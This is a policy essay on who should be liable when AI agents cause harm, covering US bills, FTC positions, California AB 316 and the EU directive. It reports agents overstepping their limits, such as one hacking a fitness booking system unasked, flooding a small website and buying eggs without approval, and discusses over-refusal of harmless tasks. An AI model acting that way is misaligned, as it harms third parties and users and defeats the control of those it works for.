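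### Immunity for developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. PYMNTS reports that developers would get this immunity only if they published key design specifications and a model card, a document that describes a model and its limitations.

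The immunity could help professionals choose safer products. Staufer and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose internal safety results, and the immunity would reward them for publishing more. A hospital that buys software for hundreds of doctors would resemble Shavell's well-informed customer, because it could read the documents, test the product and refuse to buy one with poor safeguards.

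But the condition rewards developers for disclosure even if they don't make their agents safer. In the earlier example, a developer that leaves out the $50 safeguard expects to pay $200 per user in compensation. If it could avoid paying that by publishing documents that cost $1 per user to prepare, adding the safeguard would save it nothing more in compensation. If the law instead offered immunity only to developers that built the safeguard, spending $50 would save them $200. Legislators would then have to specify which safeguards were good enough, though, and keep the list up to date.

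The White House recommended in its March 2026 framework for AI legislation that Congress stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. This protection is reasonable when a criminal deliberately misuses a general-purpose tool, since the criminal can be punished directly and the developer may have had no way of knowing about the misuse.

The framework is harder to apply to agents. The Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class didn't ask his agent to hack the booking system, but it did. If the law attributes the hack to him, the hack looks like a third party's unlawful conduct, and the framework might protect the developer. If the law attributes it to the developer, the framework doesn't apply. So a rule meant only to identify who acted would also determine whether a state could penalise the developer.

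### The federal policy dispute

By autumn, senior officials were stressing developers' responsibility. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, preferred existing liability law to new regulation.

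President Trump met AI executives the same month, and they signed a commitment to certain safety practices. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A moral commitment gives the guesthouse nothing to enforce in court. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but didn't say what would happen if they failed to.

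These positions don't necessarily contradict the March framework. A developer could be liable for its own careless design and still be protected when a criminal misuses its model. The administration has not explained what should happen when both the user's instructions and the developer's design contributed to the harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Ben Hayum, who says it is unsettled whether users "share legal responsibility for what they instruct those models to do".

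Existing law may also be too weak for the administration's purpose. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable. Most negligence and product liability law comes from the states, so the administration can't rely on existing law while overriding large parts of it.

Hujber, writing for the innovation group SSTI, reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on developing AI models but keep common-law remedies, such as negligence claims. The Trump America AI Act, the Senate draft that would repeal Section 230, goes further. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm and let states pass stronger protections.

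The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that human operators, not their tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). His position rejects the excuse that an AI system acted on its own, but leaves open which human is responsible. In the traveller's case, the operator could be the traveller or the company whose servers run the agent.

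Ferguson's record suggests some caution about blaming developers for what customers do. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that penalising a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool would discourage innovation. He could consistently hold companies responsible for agents they run themselves while opposing liability for customers' deliberate misuse. Neither position covers a customer's innocent instruction that leads to harm.

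The FTC is also investigating the industry and plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. If the agency publishes what it learns, the public could see the internal records that private settlements have kept confidential.

### Rules written for agents

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or were only partly at fault.

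If the guesthouse sued in California, neither the traveller nor the developer could avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. But the statute doesn't create a new claim or decide how to divide the loss. It gives developers a little more reason to add safeguards because it removes one possible defence. Users lose the same defence, although they had a better reason to use it.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that it would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Its supporters expect this liability to encourage companies to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

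Reports differ on what would make a developer liable. According to Roll Call, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer that had only been careless would not be liable under that test. Stanciuc reports instead that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

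A recklessness test could discourage developers from testing their agents. A company that finds a hacking risk and releases the product anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never looked might plead ignorance. After the 2026 incidents, though, large developers can hardly claim that they didn't know agents might hack. A test based on reasonable limits avoids the problem because it also covers risks the company should have found.

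Either version would leave users with some responsibility. Someone who tells an agent to get into a stranger's computer by any means is probably reckless, unlike the man who asked for a fitness class. Neither test would help the traveller whose agent booked the wrong hotel, because that isn't hacking.

At the Senate hearing where Hawley discussed his plans, the law professor Paul Ohm proposed changing the federal hacking statute so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability when an AI-related attack causes death or serious physical injury. The guesthouse would not qualify for strict liability, but it might be able to sue under the changed hacking statute.

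Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to protecting the guesthouse. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) adds that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. Even Polinsky and Shavell, who had doubts about product liability, wanted firms to be liable to third parties.

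A guesthouse that can't tell whose agent flooded its website has nobody to sue, however strict the liability rule is. Liability rules therefore work much better if agents have to identify themselves.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, would give users a right to use outside agents on large online platforms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents' providers would have to register with the FTC, keep records that can be audited in real time, avoid foreseeable harm, and follow users' instructions and expectations. Users couldn't waive these duties. In *AI AGENT Act*, Warner's office also describes a duty of loyalty to the user.

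An agent that booked a hotel without taking account of the user's flight to Rome would arguably breach the bill's duty to follow the user's expectations, but the bill doesn't specify who bears the resulting loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The FTC could penalise the provider, but the user might still have to pay for the room.

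Penalties might nevertheless work better than lawsuits for small mistakes. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* columnist's money on eggs without his approval. Almost nobody would sue over $31. If the FTC detected one such purchase in 30, a penalty of about $940 for each one detected would make the developer pay, on average, as much as users lost. The bill allows penalties based on the number of users affected, so the total could rise quickly after a widespread fault.

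The registry would also reward developers for identifying their agents, since platforms couldn't arbitrarily refuse registered agents access. But the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, as Perplexity's does. A developer might avoid registration and its duties by choosing that design, which law firms already recommend for other reasons. Shops such as Amazon might then block the developer's agent.

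Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reports that the June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, and that the technology the draft depends on was not yet ready. The guesthouse's website is far too small to benefit directly, but it would benefit if developers used the same identification everywhere, which would take little extra work once they had built it.

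### Small developers and open models

Critics of developer liability say it would hold back innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The AI LEAD Act doesn't exempt small companies, so a start-up with five employees would face the same rules as OpenAI. A large company can insure itself or spread the cost of one lawsuit over millions of users, but the same lawsuit might force the start-up to close.

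The Future of Life Institute's proposal avoids this problem by covering only frontier developers. This keeps most of the pressure on companies that can retrain the largest models, but it does nothing about a small agent developer that leaves out a confirmation screen, even though that developer can cause as much harm per user as a large one. The European directive gives small software suppliers narrower relief. They can agree with the manufacturer of the final product that they won't have to reimburse it for compensation paid to injured people, who keep their full rights.

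Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are a harder problem because their developers can't monitor the copies or force users to install updates. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes holding whoever runs the model responsible, including a person running DeepSeek on a home computer. This rule is simple, but it would remove the original developer's liability for choices it made in training, and many home users couldn't pay for serious harm.

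The Future of Life Institute would instead make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The developer would then have a reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, since it can't be recalled. The developer might also decide not to publish the model at all, which would prevent some harm but deprive researchers and small companies of a tool they can inspect and adapt.

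The AI LEAD Act is less clear about open models. A developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers of open models know that some users will remove the models' refusals. A court could decide that the developers anticipated this change and are therefore still liable for its results. The European directive at least exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

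### Excessive refusals and careless users

Liability can also lead developers to make agents that refuse too many harmless tasks. Under the AI LEAD Act, a claimant who alleges negligent design usually has to propose a reasonable alternative, and a developer could argue that a design is unreasonable if it makes the agent constantly refuse tasks like booking hotels. This protection doesn't clearly extend to strict liability claims under the bill. Warner's bill addresses the problem more directly, because a provider that must follow users' instructions could breach that duty if its agent refuses needlessly. The provider would therefore have a reason to make the agent ask a question before refusing.

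A rule limited to catastrophes would have little effect on everyday bookings, because they rarely lead to harm on the scale of 100 deaths. But it might make developers more cautious about requests involving biology or power stations, including many from legitimate researchers.

Another objection is that developers shouldn't be liable for their customers' carelessness. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, notes that a product's maker may avoid liability if the user modified the product or used it abnormally. It suggests that prompting an AI tool to break securities law might count as either. This argument is much stronger when a user requests a fraudulent document than when a traveller enters an ambiguous destination such as "Naples".

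The European directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. The AI LEAD Act has no similar provision for careless claimants, though a court might borrow one from state law. Congress could add such a provision and specify that failing to notice an ambiguous confirmation screen isn't carelessness.

### Proving that an agent was defective

Liability has little effect if injured people can't prove their claims. If they recover less than a third of their losses, the developer in the earlier example saves money by leaving out the safeguard.

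The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* suggests that more hacking incidents would make it easier to argue that future ones were foreseeable. That would help with one part of a negligence claim, but the guesthouse would still have to find out what the developer did before releasing the agent, and why.

The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and this one didn't result solely from something else. The inference fits an agent that sends 50,000 requests to a small website in an evening better than it fits the Naples booking, where the developer could blame the ambiguous request. The provision is also limited to negligent design claims, in which the claimant must still show a lack of care, and inferring that the product was defective doesn't fully establish that.

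In product liability cases, European courts will be able to order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the developer doesn't comply. They must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. These rules give developers a reason to keep good records, since missing logs could count against them. If the directive covered the guesthouse's losses, these rules would help it more than almost any change to the fault standard.

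Haykel discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay injured people from a fund without proof that anyone was to blame. The traveller could get $600 back through a simple claim form. The fund's effect on safeguards would depend on how it was financed. If every developer paid the same levy, making an agent safer would not reduce its developer's payments. Building the safeguard would reduce them if the fund charged according to each agent's record of losses, provided that users reported their losses and the fund could identify whose agent caused them.
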